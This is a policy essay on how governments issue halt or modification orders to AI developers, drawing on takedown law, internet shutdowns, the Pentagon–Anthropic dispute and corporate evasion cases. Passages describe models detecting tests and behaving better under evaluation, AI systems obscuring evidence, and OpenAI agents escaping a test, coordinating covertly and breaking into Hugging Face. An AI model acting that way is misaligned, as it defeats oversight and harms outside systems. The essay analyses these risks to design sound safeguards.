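A web address that leads nowhere would presumably count as a manifest error. A dispute about whether a video glorifies an attack or reports on it probably would not, even though the regulation exempts journalism, because the host can still carry out the order. An order without reasons would breach the regulation, but it may not count as a manifest error either, because the host would still know exactly what to remove.

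Pausing the whole deadline makes sense when a takedown order covers a single item, because a host given the wrong address has nothing to take down. But a law on halting AI systems should pause the deadline only for the unclear part of an order.

The regulation offsets the short deadline with a quick review by a second authority. Many hosts receive orders from an EU country other than the one where they are based. The issuing authority must then send a copy to its counterpart in the host's home country, which has 72 hours to review the order on its own initiative. The host or the user can also request a review within 48 hours of learning of the order or the removal, and the home authority must decide within 72 hours of that request. If it finds that the order seriously or manifestly breaches the regulation or fundamental rights, the order lapses and the host must immediately restore the content,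 which it is required to preserve for six months.

A host can therefore comply without delay and still win its case about five days after receiving the order, without going to court. This is "comply and contest" with a deadline for the reviewer. Anthropic had no similar process in June 2026 and had to persuade the department that issued the order, which took 18 days.

An order from the host's own country doesn't get a second opinion, although users can challenge any removal order in the national courts, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Regulation on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online enters into force* explains. Where an order is reviewed, the reviewer looks only for serious or manifest breaches and may be reluctant to overrule a fellow authority.

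Orders have also been rare. The European Commission knew of at least 349 by the end of 2023, about a year and a half after the rules took effect. Staff can read 349 orders carefully, which nobody could do with 108 million copyright requests.

### Bad orders and the firms that receive them

X, formerly Twitter, told an Indian court that it had received 29,118 government removal requests between January and June 2025 and had complied with 26,641 (91.49 per cent), according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of 'Sahyog' portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. X had reason to emphasize its compliance, because a judge had found that it intended to defy Indian law. The totals don't show why X turned down the other 2,477 requests. It may have thought some were unlawful, and others may have named the wrong account.

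A high compliance rate does not prove that the orders were sound. On 21 August 2026, Meta blocked the Facebook page of Haryana 24 News Network, an Indian news company, after a notice from a district police superintendent. The police said that one of the company's directors was using the page to intimidate the victim in an extortion case. But such a notice must come from an officer ranked Deputy Inspector General or higher, and a superintendent ranks lower. Mehta (2026) reports in *Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders* that the Punjab and Haryana High Court set the notice aside on 5 October and ordered the page restored within 24 hours.

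Someone could have found that defect by comparing the sender's rank with the rule, without knowing anything about the extortion case. The state argued that it had delegated the power to the superintendent, but could not point to any provision that allowed this. The page was down for more than six weeks because of a fault that a facial check should catch in minutes.

The news company couldn't have caught it either, because nobody had sent the company the notice. The court held that when the authorities write to the platform, they must give the user a copy, according to Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*.

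In another Indian case, warning users helped prevent a wrongful takedown. X told two digital-rights groups, the Internet Freedom Foundation and the Software Freedom Law Centre, that it had received notices, apparently from the Delhi Police, seeking action against their accounts and posts. The groups doubted that the notices were authentic and went to court. According to WebIndia123's *Delhi HC disposes of IFF, SFLC pleas* (2026), X investigated and concluded that an impostor had sent them. In November 2026, it promised the court that it would take no action against the accounts. If X had removed the accounts as soon as it received the notices, the impostor could have silenced two of the groups most likely to object to government censorship.

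### X's refusal in Brazil and lawsuit in India

In Brazil, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court ordered X to block accounts as part of investigations into disinformation and attacks on Brazilian democracy. X called the orders illegal censorship and stopped complying. In August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazilian law required X to have a representative, but it ignored a deadline to name a new one. On 30 August, Moraes ordered the telecoms regulator to have internet providers block X across the country, and a panel of the court upheld the decision three days later.

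X gave in within weeks. It named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid about $5 million in fines, and Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October. The dispute had begun with a limited number of accounts, but it left more than 20 million Brazilians without the service for 39 days.

X's complaints had some substance. Moraes had ordered X to block whole accounts rather than particular posts, and had issued some of the orders in secret, which made them hard for users to contest. But refusing to comply did not win X a ruling on those complaints, and it led to a national block on the whole platform. The same could happen to AI developers, since a government that cannot make a developer withdraw one model may still be able to have internet providers block all of the developer's services.

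In India, X has obeyed most removal orders while fighting Sahyog, the government portal through which officials send removal notices to platforms. The Wire reported in 2025 that X was the only major tech company that had not joined the portal.

X disputes the legal basis for the notices. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the government block content if it follows a set procedure with safeguards. The portal's notices rely instead on section 79(3)(b), the provision that *Shreya Singhal* interpreted. X contends that officials cannot use it to issue their own blocking orders, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. This is a serious legal question that a lawyer can spot from the section number without looking at the content.

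The Karnataka High Court rejected X's case in September 2025. Bose (2025) reports in *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil* that the judge cautioned against relying too heavily on *Shreya Singhal* or on American free-speech law. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal* criticised the 351-page judgment for upholding broad executive power while "paying lip service" to constitutional limits.

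X appealed, but in July 2026 the Supreme Court of India paused that appeal and three related cases while it considered a government request to take them over. In September the Bombay High Court indefinitely adjourned the two cases before it (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*, 2026). X had meanwhile asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join the portal (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026).

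X did better in India than in Brazil because its service stayed up while it argued its case. The people who wrote the removed posts have done less well, because they still had no final answer nearly a year after the Karnataka ruling. A developer that complied with a halt order and waited that long would probably have replaced the model before winning its case.

### From one post to a whole service

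Most mistaken removals hide one post, page or link. The host can usually restore it in seconds, and the author can publish it elsewhere in the meantime. Lawmakers can accept many such mistakes in return for speed, although those harmed, such as the Haryana news company, might object. A wrongful halt cuts off every user at once, and a business that has built its product around a model can't simply post the model elsewhere. A missed halt can also do far more harm than one post that stays up too long, so a halt law can't guard against one error by tolerating the other.

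The incentives in section 512 would work especially badly if applied to AI developers. Suppose a developer were immune from lawsuits over misuse of its model only if it withdrew the model promptly after anyone reported a serious jailbreak. A competitor could then send a report and force the developer to either withdraw the model or lose its immunity. If these reports resembled copyright notices, a fair share would be questionable. Private reports are valuable as warnings, as Amazon's was, but a duty to halt should begin only when an official has examined the evidence and signed an order.

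The EU's rules on what an order must contain are much easier to borrow. A European authority has to give reasons, identify the exact item, prove its identity and explain how to appeal before it can have a single video removed. An agency halting a service with millions of users can hardly object to doing the same. The 72-hour review may need more time, because an official can watch a video in minutes but testing a model's safeguards could take weeks. A reviewer could still decide within three days whether the agency has any evidence and whether a narrower order would do.

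India has already used a content law to halt a whole service. On 16 June 2026, four days after Lutnick's letter, the government blocked Telegram, a messaging app with 150 million Indian users. The six-day block followed leaks of a medical-school entrance exam and relied on section 69A, which allows the government to block "information". The Delhi High Court upheld the block on 19 June, reasoning that a platform is itself information because it involves software and code.

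Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, thinks the statute's text can support that reading but objects that the court gave no principle to limit it. Narayan (2026), in *No Safe Harbour*, a lawyer's commentary, calls the reading strained. The procedural rules under section 69A are written for blocking particular posts or web addresses, and Narayan argues that Parliament would have explicitly stated a power to block entire platforms. AI models are also software, so under the court's reasoning the Indian government could presumably block one under the same section, using a procedure designed for individual posts.

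## How governments and developers misuse the arrangement

The legal reasoning behind India's block on Telegram in June 2026 was unusual, but governments cut off phone networks, internet access or popular apps hundreds of times a year, and they often need private companies to do it. These shutdowns are the fullest record of what happens when a state can halt a service through firms that have little room to refuse.

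### How often governments shut down networks

*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Armed conflict triggered 125 of them, and protests or political instability triggered 64. Another 12 came around elections. Authorities imposed 11 during school or university exams to stop cheating.

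Governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. When they gave a reason, they usually cited national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties.

The figure of 313 shutdowns is a fair guide to how often people lose service, but a poor one to how often companies receive orders. Rosson and Anthonio compiled it from technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts, and they include blocks on single platforms, jamming, and airstrikes that knocked out power or telecoms equipment. They count a whole exam period as one shutdown, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns cover 36 separate nationwide disruptions and 16 more in its Kurdistan region. They expect to have missed some cases, and they wrote the report for Access Now, which campaigns against all shutdowns.

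### What phone companies achieved

On 28 January 2011, three days into the protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's authorities ordered all mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone complied and said Egyptian law gave it no choice. Voice service returned a day later and the internet on 2 February. The authorities also used their emergency powers to make operators send text messages supporting the government, one of which advertised a rally. The messages went out on Vodafone's network, although the company objected that they did not name their real author.

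Checking that the order was valid on its face would not have helped Vodafone's customers, because it came from a competent authority under a real law that put too few limits on the power. Vodafone said the authorities could have closed the network themselves, and restoring it would then have taken much longer. An AI developer with its servers abroad is in a stronger position, because the government giving the order can block users from reaching the model but can't switch it off.

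In January 2019, Econet, Zimbabwe's largest mobile operator, obeyed a government order to shut off the internet, but told its customers about the directive and said its lawyers had advised it to comply until a court ruled. Two civil-society groups sued. Within a week the High Court set the directive aside, because the minister behind it had no authority under the act he had used. Because Econet had disclosed the directive, others could challenge it in court while the company complied.

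Publishing an order can also expose a false explanation. In May 2014, days after a coup in Thailand, Facebook briefly stopped working there, and the junta blamed a technical fault. Telenor, the Norwegian company behind the Thai operator dtac, then disclosed that the telecoms regulator had ordered the block. The regulator was furious, and dtac apologised.

Telenor tried the same approach in Myanmar after the army seized power on 1 February 2021. It published the directives it received, including orders to block Facebook and Twitter, and publicly questioned whether they were necessary and proportionate. After two weeks it announced that it could no longer publish them. In July it agreed to sell the business, which had about 18 million customers, and later said that the authorities had been pressing it to activate interception equipment. The sale closed in March 2022, and a local company with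 reported links to the army became the majority owner. By selling, Telenor avoided taking part in the surveillance, but the new owner got its customers' records. An AI developer can leave less behind when it exits a country, provided that nobody there holds a copy of its model's weights or its users' data.

The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and human-rights groups that Vodafone and Telenor joined, asks its members to request written orders and interpret them narrowly. It is harder to say how often operators narrow an order, because a company that persuades an official to block one app instead of the whole internet has little reason to announce it.

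India tried to control communications shutdowns with rules issued in 2017. Only the most senior home-affairs official of the national government or a state could normally order one. The official had to give reasons, and a committee had to review the order within five working days. The national government nevertheless cut off communications in Kashmir in August 2019, and it did not produce all the orders when Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, challenged them. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the government must publish such orders, may not suspend the internet indefinitely, and must keep any suspension proportionate. However, the Court left the Kashmir shutdown in place and told officials to review it, and fast mobile internet returned only in February 2021.

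Lawyers can cite the ruling, but it did not end the shutdowns. Rosson and Anthonio counted 65 in India in 2025, second only to Myanmar's 95. They write that Indian authorities must "technically" publish their orders. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) also shows India far ahead of every other country over that longer period. The rules now limit each order to 15 days, but officials can issue another when it runs out.

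Outsiders have reason to be suspicious of a halt order that is unpublished, has no end date and arrives during a protest or just before an election. Publication is probably the most useful safeguard, since users can't challenge an order they don't know about. Publication works much better when an independent court can act within days, as in Zimbabwe, than when review takes months, as in Kashmir.

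### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest evidence that the US government may have punished an AI developer for disagreeing with it comes from a dispute that began months before the export order. The Defense Department had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

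On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

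None of this was a halt order, because Claude stayed available to everyone else. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the measures violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. A government may choose its suppliers, but she found that the measures went far beyond that. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and had misused a procurement law that concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

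The government's main technical argument failed in the case. The Pentagon had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. An ordinary halt order to Anthropic would therefore not stop models running there either.

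Four weeks later another court reached the opposite result on a second designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under that act. The court upheld this one by two votes to one on 25 September and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly restricted model might stop working during an operation.

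CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains the disagreement in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority deferred to the department on national security and read the statute as covering "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so a supplier could be a risk without any hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on that point alone, arguing that Congress had meant the statute for people who subvert systems by deception.

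The rulings can be partly reconciled, because Lin struck down a ban across the whole government and a boycott by military contractors, whereas the appeals court upheld a narrower exclusion under a different law. But they contradict each other on the government's motive. Lin's account is more persuasive because she tested the government's explanation against what officials wrote and did at the time. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

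### Whether the June order was a pretext

Lin relied on several signs that the Pentagon's official reason for its measures was not the real one. Anyone can look for the same signs in the export order of June 2026.

| Sign of pretext | The Pentagon's measures | The June export order |
|---|---|---|
| Officials write down their reasons late or never | The only written rationale is dated three days after the announcement | The letter gave no reasons |
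| The government trusted the company until the dispute | Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance and consistent praise | Anthropic says officials approved the release |
| Officials later act as if the danger were not real | A senior official wrote "we are very close here" about a deal the day after the designation | Commerce lifted the controls once Anthropic had a new safeguard, as one would expect if the danger was real |
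| The measure is much wider than the danger | It covered agencies with no security role and contractors' unrelated business | It covered all foreign persons, including Anthropic's staff |
| Similar companies escape | The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models | Rival models stayed on sale, but officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| Officials object to what the company says | Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" | The letter didn't mention it, but unnamed officials complained about Anthropic's attitude |

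The earlier dispute made the June letter's stated reasons hard to trust. Both lawsuits were pending when it arrived, and the Washington appeals court had heard arguments 24 days earlier. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, sees a pattern in which the administration increases the pressure whenever Anthropic declines a request. A commentary from the R Street Institute calls the order a selective use of export controls against a disfavoured firm. It adds that the same jailbreak worked on GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict, but the commentary cites no test of its own.

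There is also evidence against a vendetta. A different department issued the June order. In April, according to Lin's ruling, White House officials had held what Anthropic itself called productive talks about using its Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency was already deploying it. Officials also pressured OpenAI two weeks after the order, which suggests they were worried about powerful models in general. One court has found that the government retaliated in February and March, but another has rejected that claim. It is reasonable to suspect that the June order was retaliation, but it is only a suspicion.

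The best safeguard is to require the agency to write down its evidence and reasons before it acts, including why a narrower measure would not be enough. The Pentagon did not record which less intrusive measures it had considered, even though the law required it to find that none was reasonably available. An agency with a genuine concern loses little by documenting its reasons, but one that wants to punish a critic has to invent a technical case that outside experts can then refute.

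### When a rival supplies the evidence

CEPA points out that Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak in Fable, both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. The White House said the report came from "a highly credible trusted partner".

It is well established that Amazon reported a real technique, but much less clear that the company wanted to hurt Anthropic. Amazon develops its own models, so it could gain from a rival's trouble, but it also stood to lose because it invests in Anthropic and sells Claude. No published evidence shows that Amazon exaggerated the danger, and a company that finds a security flaw ought to report it.

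Still, other businesses have used complaints against competitors often enough to justify some caution. In 2006, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter studied copyright notices asking Google to remove links from its search results and found that 57 per cent came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. Many of those complaints may have been justified, but a business has a reason to complain about a rival whether or not the complaint is valid.

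Before an agency issues an order based on a competitor's report, it should repeat the test and try the same technique on the competitor's own models. Skipping either step is a warning sign of misuse. The agency should also ask the source to declare its financial interests, and it should give the developer the technical details. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence in June. An agency may sometimes need to keep a source anonymous, but it can usually still describe the flaw.

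### Orders to change what a model says

A government that has a model modified, rather than suspended, can influence what millions of people read. Egypt's pro-government text messages were a crude version of this, and recipients could at least see that they were propaganda. It is much harder to notice that a chatbot politely avoids a subject or always describes a minister favourably.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI openly require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer there has a legal duty to control its model's politics. In democracies, most of the evidence concerns informal pressure. In February 2024, Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had described policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist. A junior minister replied that the answer broke Indian law, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem.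 A week later the ministry advised platforms to get the government's permission before offering unreliable AI models, but it dropped that requirement within two weeks. The minister's complaint was clearly about political content, but it is only a plausible guess that it led to the advisory, because officials presented the advisory as a general measure against unreliable AI.

The Pentagon's demand was different because it wanted to remove restrictions on its own use of Claude, not change the answers the public received. But Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that an administration may consider forcing a company to supply a model on terms the company thinks unsafe.

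A legitimate modification order names a dangerous ability and a test for whether the change has worked. An order that names a topic, a politician or a point of view deserves suspicion. Lawmakers can guard against such orders by listing the dangers that justify a modification, as Amodei proposed with his four risks. They should also require the agency to publish what it asked the developer to change. The agency could withhold details that would help attackers and still disclose the subject. Researchers could then ask the model the same political questions before and after the change, and check whether its answers had shifted on anything the order did not mention.

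### Developers with a stake in the answer

Developers have their own reasons to misuse the arrangement, and the most common is money. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation alone cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A company that expects losses on that scale can reach a convenient conclusion without lying if it scrutinises the government's evidence more severely than its own.

Anthropic's first public statement on the Fable jailbreak left out the exploit code, which is a mild example of the problem. The omission may have come from haste, but it favoured the company, and its customers had no way to notice it at the time.

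Developers do not always put money first, however. Anthropic risked a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million by keeping its two restrictions. Taking a stand may have helped its reputation with other customers, but it could hardly have expected that to make up for billions in lost business. The episode is decent evidence that a developer can act on a principle at its own expense, but not that the developer will judge correctly or that another company would do the same.

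A developer's standards of proof are easier to check than its motives. If it released a model after a few weeks of testing but demands months of evidence before withdrawing it, it is probably protecting the product. It could reduce that suspicion by publishing, before any dispute, which findings would make it withdraw a model. An independent reviewer would also help, but the developer should not choose the reviewer alone, as Anthropic did with Moussouris. The strongest safeguard is to keep the system off during the dispute, so the developer can't earn money from it by stalling.

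### Obeying in form only

A company can also obey an order in a way that defeats the order's purpose. In 2021, a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, decided most of *Epic Games v. Apple* in Apple's favour, but ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to payment options outside its App Store. Apple usually took 30 per cent of purchases made inside apps. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed the links but charged 27 per cent on purchases that customers made within seven days of using one. Developers also had to pay someone else to process the payment, so most would have saved nothing. Apple also restricted how the links could look and showed customers a full-screen warning before they left the app.

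By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links. Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt in April 2025. She found from internal documents that Apple had deliberately chosen the most anticompetitive option at each step, and that a finance executive had lied under oath about how the company arrived at the 27 per cent. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding, but it thought a complete ban on commissions went too far, and it left room for Apple to charge some commission.

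Apple's argument had some basis, since the order did not mention commissions and Apple said it was entitled to payment for its technology. The internal documents mattered so much because, from outside, a company that exploits a gap in an order looks much like one that has read the order carefully.

A developer could do something similar with a modification order. Told to stop a model from helping hackers, it might install a filter that catches the exact phrase in the government's report but lets through any rewording. It might also withdraw a model under one name while leaving it available inside another product. Both tactics can be recognized by the order's having almost no practical effect, as with Apple's 34 applicants. If the same requests still work a week later, or customers still receive the halted model's answers, someone should ask why.

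If the order includes a test, a senior employee should certify that the model has passed it, and a court should be able to demand records of the developer's internal discussions if the certificate looks doubtful. A developer should come under suspicion if it knew about a better fix of similar cost and chose the worse one. A weak fix alone isn't proof of bad faith, since even an honest developer may fail to block every version of a jailbreak.

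### Hiding the facts from regulators

Volkswagen cheated on official emissions tests rather than exploiting a gap in its instructions. It installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected when a car was being tested. The car controlled its pollution properly during the test, but on the road it could emit up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

Regulators had certified the cars for years. The fraud began to come to light in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University fixed measuring equipment to cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall. The recall's software update made the cars better at recognising a test, because it also used the position of the steering wheel. California's regulator tested the cars again, found that the pollution had hardly improved and kept asking questions. Volkswagen admitted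 the deception in September 2015. It later pleaded guilty to charges that included obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents.

This kind of deception would be technically easy for an AI developer. It runs the model on its own servers and can often tell which accounts belong to government testers, so it could give those testers a safer version than everyone else gets. No public evidence suggests that any developer has done this after a halt or modification order. Regulators should still plan for it, since a car maker deceived its testers with far less control over its product after the sale.

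A developer could deceive inspectors by giving them a different version of the model from the one customers use. Inspectors can check for this by opening accounts under other names, paying like any other customer and repeating their tests without warning. Worse behavior in these tests than in the official ones would not prove fraud, because some models can detect tests and behave better during them without any instruction from the developer. To rule out that explanation, inspectors would need records of which version of the model answered each request. A halt law should therefore require developers to keep those records, and should protect employees who report that someone has falsified them.

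### Shutting down too much on purpose

A developer could also try to make the government unpopular by carrying out a halt order too broadly. If an agency orders it to cut off one group of users, the developer could cut off everyone, expecting them to complain to the agency.

In February 2021, when Australia's parliament was about to pass a law making large platforms pay for news, Facebook removed news from its Australian service. It also blocked the pages of health departments, fire services and charities, just before the country began Covid-19 vaccinations. Facebook said the law's definition of news was unclear and that it had blocked the other pages by mistake. It quickly restored many of them. Within a week, the government agreed to amend the law. In 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported that whistleblowers had accused Facebook of deliberately making the block too broad as a negotiating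 tactic. Facebook denied this and said its documents showed that it had meant to exempt government pages.

Even with leaked documents, outsiders could not agree on whether Facebook had planned the damage. The company had something to gain from overblocking, but it also had a plausible innocent explanation, that it made mistakes while building the blocking tool in a hurry.

The charge would be even harder to prove against Anthropic. Complaints from the Americans it cut off presumably helped its case, but it could not sort its users that evening, and the penalties gave it good reason to cut off too many rather than too few. The R Street commentary adds that users can disguise their location with a virtual private network, so blocking by location would not have been reliable either. A company that wanted only to obey the law would probably have done the same.

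The best evidence of a developer's intent would come later, because each day after an emergency shutdown makes it harder to argue that there was no time to be more precise. A critic could reasonably ask why Anthropic did not use the 18 days of the restriction to verify American users, as banks verify their customers. A fair answer is that building such a system for a very large public service takes time, that many people would refuse to hand over a passport to use a chatbot, and that Anthropic was negotiating an end to the whole restriction. These arguments do not establish what Anthropic intended.

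An agency can limit the damage without proving intent, however. It can require the developer to explain within a day or two why it could not use a narrower block, and to restore access by a set date for users the order didn't cover. A regulator could also ask large developers to show in advance which groups of customers they can separate, for example by country or type of account. A developer that has shown in a drill that it can cut off a single group in an hour will struggle to explain why it cut off everyone under a real order.

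## How much judgment to leave to the developer

Governments have shut down services to silence critics, and companies have evaded orders to protect their revenue, so neither deserves complete trust. After checking that a halt order is valid on its face, the developer could stop the system and contest the order afterwards, or keep it running while deciding whether the order is justified.

### The case for obeying first

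AI systems can do a lot of damage while a company properly reviews an order. Perez describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and reached the open internet. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they set up a message board, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. OpenAI was only testing these agents, but agents that customers already use could act just as quickly.

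Speed helps only if the order is right, since carrying out a bad order quickly just causes the damage sooner. But judging whether an order is right can take a long time. Anthropic did not publish its comparison of Fable with eight other models until more than two weeks after the order.

Democratic authority is a deeper reason to obey. Someone has to decide how much risk of a cyberattack the public should bear in return for a useful product, and voters can remove a government that decides badly, but they can't remove a company's board. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a Harvard Law Review chapter on how technology companies answer surveillance requests, similarly argues that the balance between privacy and security is a question of public policy that a private corporation probably shouldn't settle.

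Officials have democratic authority only within the laws that legislators have passed. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, argued that the order went beyond every statute that might support it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great importance. If Legion is right, Anthropic was obeying a cabinet secretary who lacked authority from Congress.

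Rozenshtein's earlier article *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) suggests how to reconcile these two points. Companies strengthen democratic control when their resistance brings Congress and the courts into a dispute, but weaken it when they redesign their products so that the government cannot use its legal powers. By the same reasoning, a developer that sues over a halt order supports democratic control, while one that keeps the model running replaces the government's decision with its own.

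Discretion would also lead to different outcomes for similar companies. In 2006 Google refused a US government subpoena for its users' search queries and eventually handed over only some of the records. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with similar subpoenas without objecting. *Cooperation or Resistance?* recounts that Google resisted the subpoena days before it launched a censored search engine in China, and that many commentators suspected it wanted to improve its reputation on privacy. If developers could weigh halt orders this freely, one of two equally dangerous models might stay online because its owner needed good publicity. The company that obeyed would lose customers to the one that didn't.

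But even if every company obeys, they are treated equally only if the government issues its orders evenly. Three days after the June order, Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials did soon ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, but they did not order it to. Rasser wants a single review process for every developer whose model raises comparable security questions. That is a better remedy than leaving compliance to each developer's discretion, because most companies that receive an order will probably feel singled out.

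The developer's conflict of interest is probably the best reason not to leave the decision to it. Perez points out that the developer usually knows a model's abilities first and most fully, but also has legal, financial and reputational reasons to keep the model running. It may even have to rely on the suspect model to assess the risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, acknowledges that AI systems might eventually do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and be good at "obfuscation of evidence". It calls for very high standards of evidence in response, which Perez considers a poor answer to models that can hide evidence. A company could then review an order honestly and still reach the wrong conclusion because the model had misled it.

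Because the developer has a conflict of interest, it should not decide whether a halt is justified, but it can still give evidence. Courts routinely hear evidence from interested parties, and outsiders can test that evidence, as they could with Anthropic's comparison of Fable and other models. Officials can have conflicts too, so someone outside both the company and the agency should make the final decision.

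Officials may also have intelligence that they cannot share. Suppose an informant has told them that a hostile group is already using a model to prepare an attack. Without that information, even a developer that knows exactly what the model can do could refuse the order in good faith and be badly wrong.

An official with no evidence can make the same claim. *Secrecy Surrogates*, a Virginia Law Review article, argues that technology companies can check the executive's secret operations because they know the targets well and sometimes control them. According to a summary in Lawfare, they can also force officials to justify their decisions to someone outside the executive branch. This works only if officials show the evidence to someone at the company. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, yet it says the government gave it only verbal evidence in June. If officials will not trust even cleared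 employees with their evidence, they should have to show it to a judge or another independent reviewer.

### The case for letting the developer decide

Developers often understand their models much better than the officials who want to halt them. Rasser reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. A developer can also look for real attacks in its own records. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. Officials who had seen only a demonstration of a jailbreak could not have known whether anyone was using it.

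The testing centre has nevertheless carried out more than 40 evaluations. Rasser argues that a properly funded agency could check an urgent claim in 72 hours, because it would only need to compare one reported exploit with its earlier tests of the same model. That seems plausible for a narrow jailbreak, but less so for an ability that nobody had thought to test.

Developers can also misunderstand their own systems. OpenAI took four days to trace the July intrusion to its own agents, and by then Hugging Face had stopped it without knowing its source. A developer doesn't need the power to keep a model running to share what it knows. It can send its test results to the agency or a court within hours of switching the model off.

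Another argument for discretion is that companies can check abuses of power that their users cannot. *Cooperation or Resistance?* notes that large technology companies have the legal standing and money to sue, and that they see enough requests to recognise an unusual one. Facebook alone received 32,716 from American law enforcement in the first half of 2017. In 2016 Microsoft sued the government for routinely attaching secrecy orders, often with no end date, to demands for customers' data. The customers could hardly have sued, because the orders kept them from learning about the demands. Microsoft dropped the case after the Justice Department issued stricter guidelines in October 2017.

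Other companies have been much less protective of their users. During the Second World War, Western Union began giving American intelligence agencies copies of all international cables, and it continued for thirty years after the war without any legal basis. So discretion protects users only if the company wants to use it for that purpose. AI developers also lack some of Microsoft's advantages, since a company that receives its first halt order has no earlier ones to compare it with.

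Microsoft also won its change in policy without a power to refuse. It had to hand over the data while it challenged the secrecy, which is close to "comply and contest". A developer needs more than that only if no court will act in time. A government that halts a chatbot for the five days before an election may get everything it wanted before a judge hears the case. If the government also controls the courts, a developer has a good moral case for refusing and leaving the government to block the service itself, although the government may punish the developer's local staff.

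Finally, the developer may know who depends on the system. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes a deployed model as a service that hundreds of millions of people depend on. According to Rasser, Legion told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. An official who has just watched a jailbreak demonstration may not be thinking about such customers.

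Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that sudden halts give foreign governments and businesses a reason not to rely on American AI. They point out that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its downloadable GLM-5.2 model the day after the June order and advertised its borderless access. Z.ai must have been training the model long before the order, so the order could have influenced the advertising but is very unlikely to have led Z.ai to build the model. The loss of trust may still be real, and an agency should count it as a harm when deciding whether to halt a model.

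But a developer has incomplete knowledge of how its customers use its model. Perez observes that banks, hospitals and airlines encounter AI failures before the model's provider does. A company that sells through a cloud platform may not know that a hospital uses its model to sort emergency patients. The customers it knows best are probably the ones that pay it most, so its concern for them is hard to separate from its concern for revenue. If the developer knows that an immediate stop would put someone's life at risk, it should be able to delay the halt for that use and tell the agency at once, but it should still halt the model for everyone else.

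### Putting numbers on the choice

People who disagree about the developer's role often have different situations in mind. Some imagine a careful agency facing an imminent attack, and others imagine a vindictive minister. A simple model of expected loss, meaning the average loss over many orders, shows how much these assumptions matter. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

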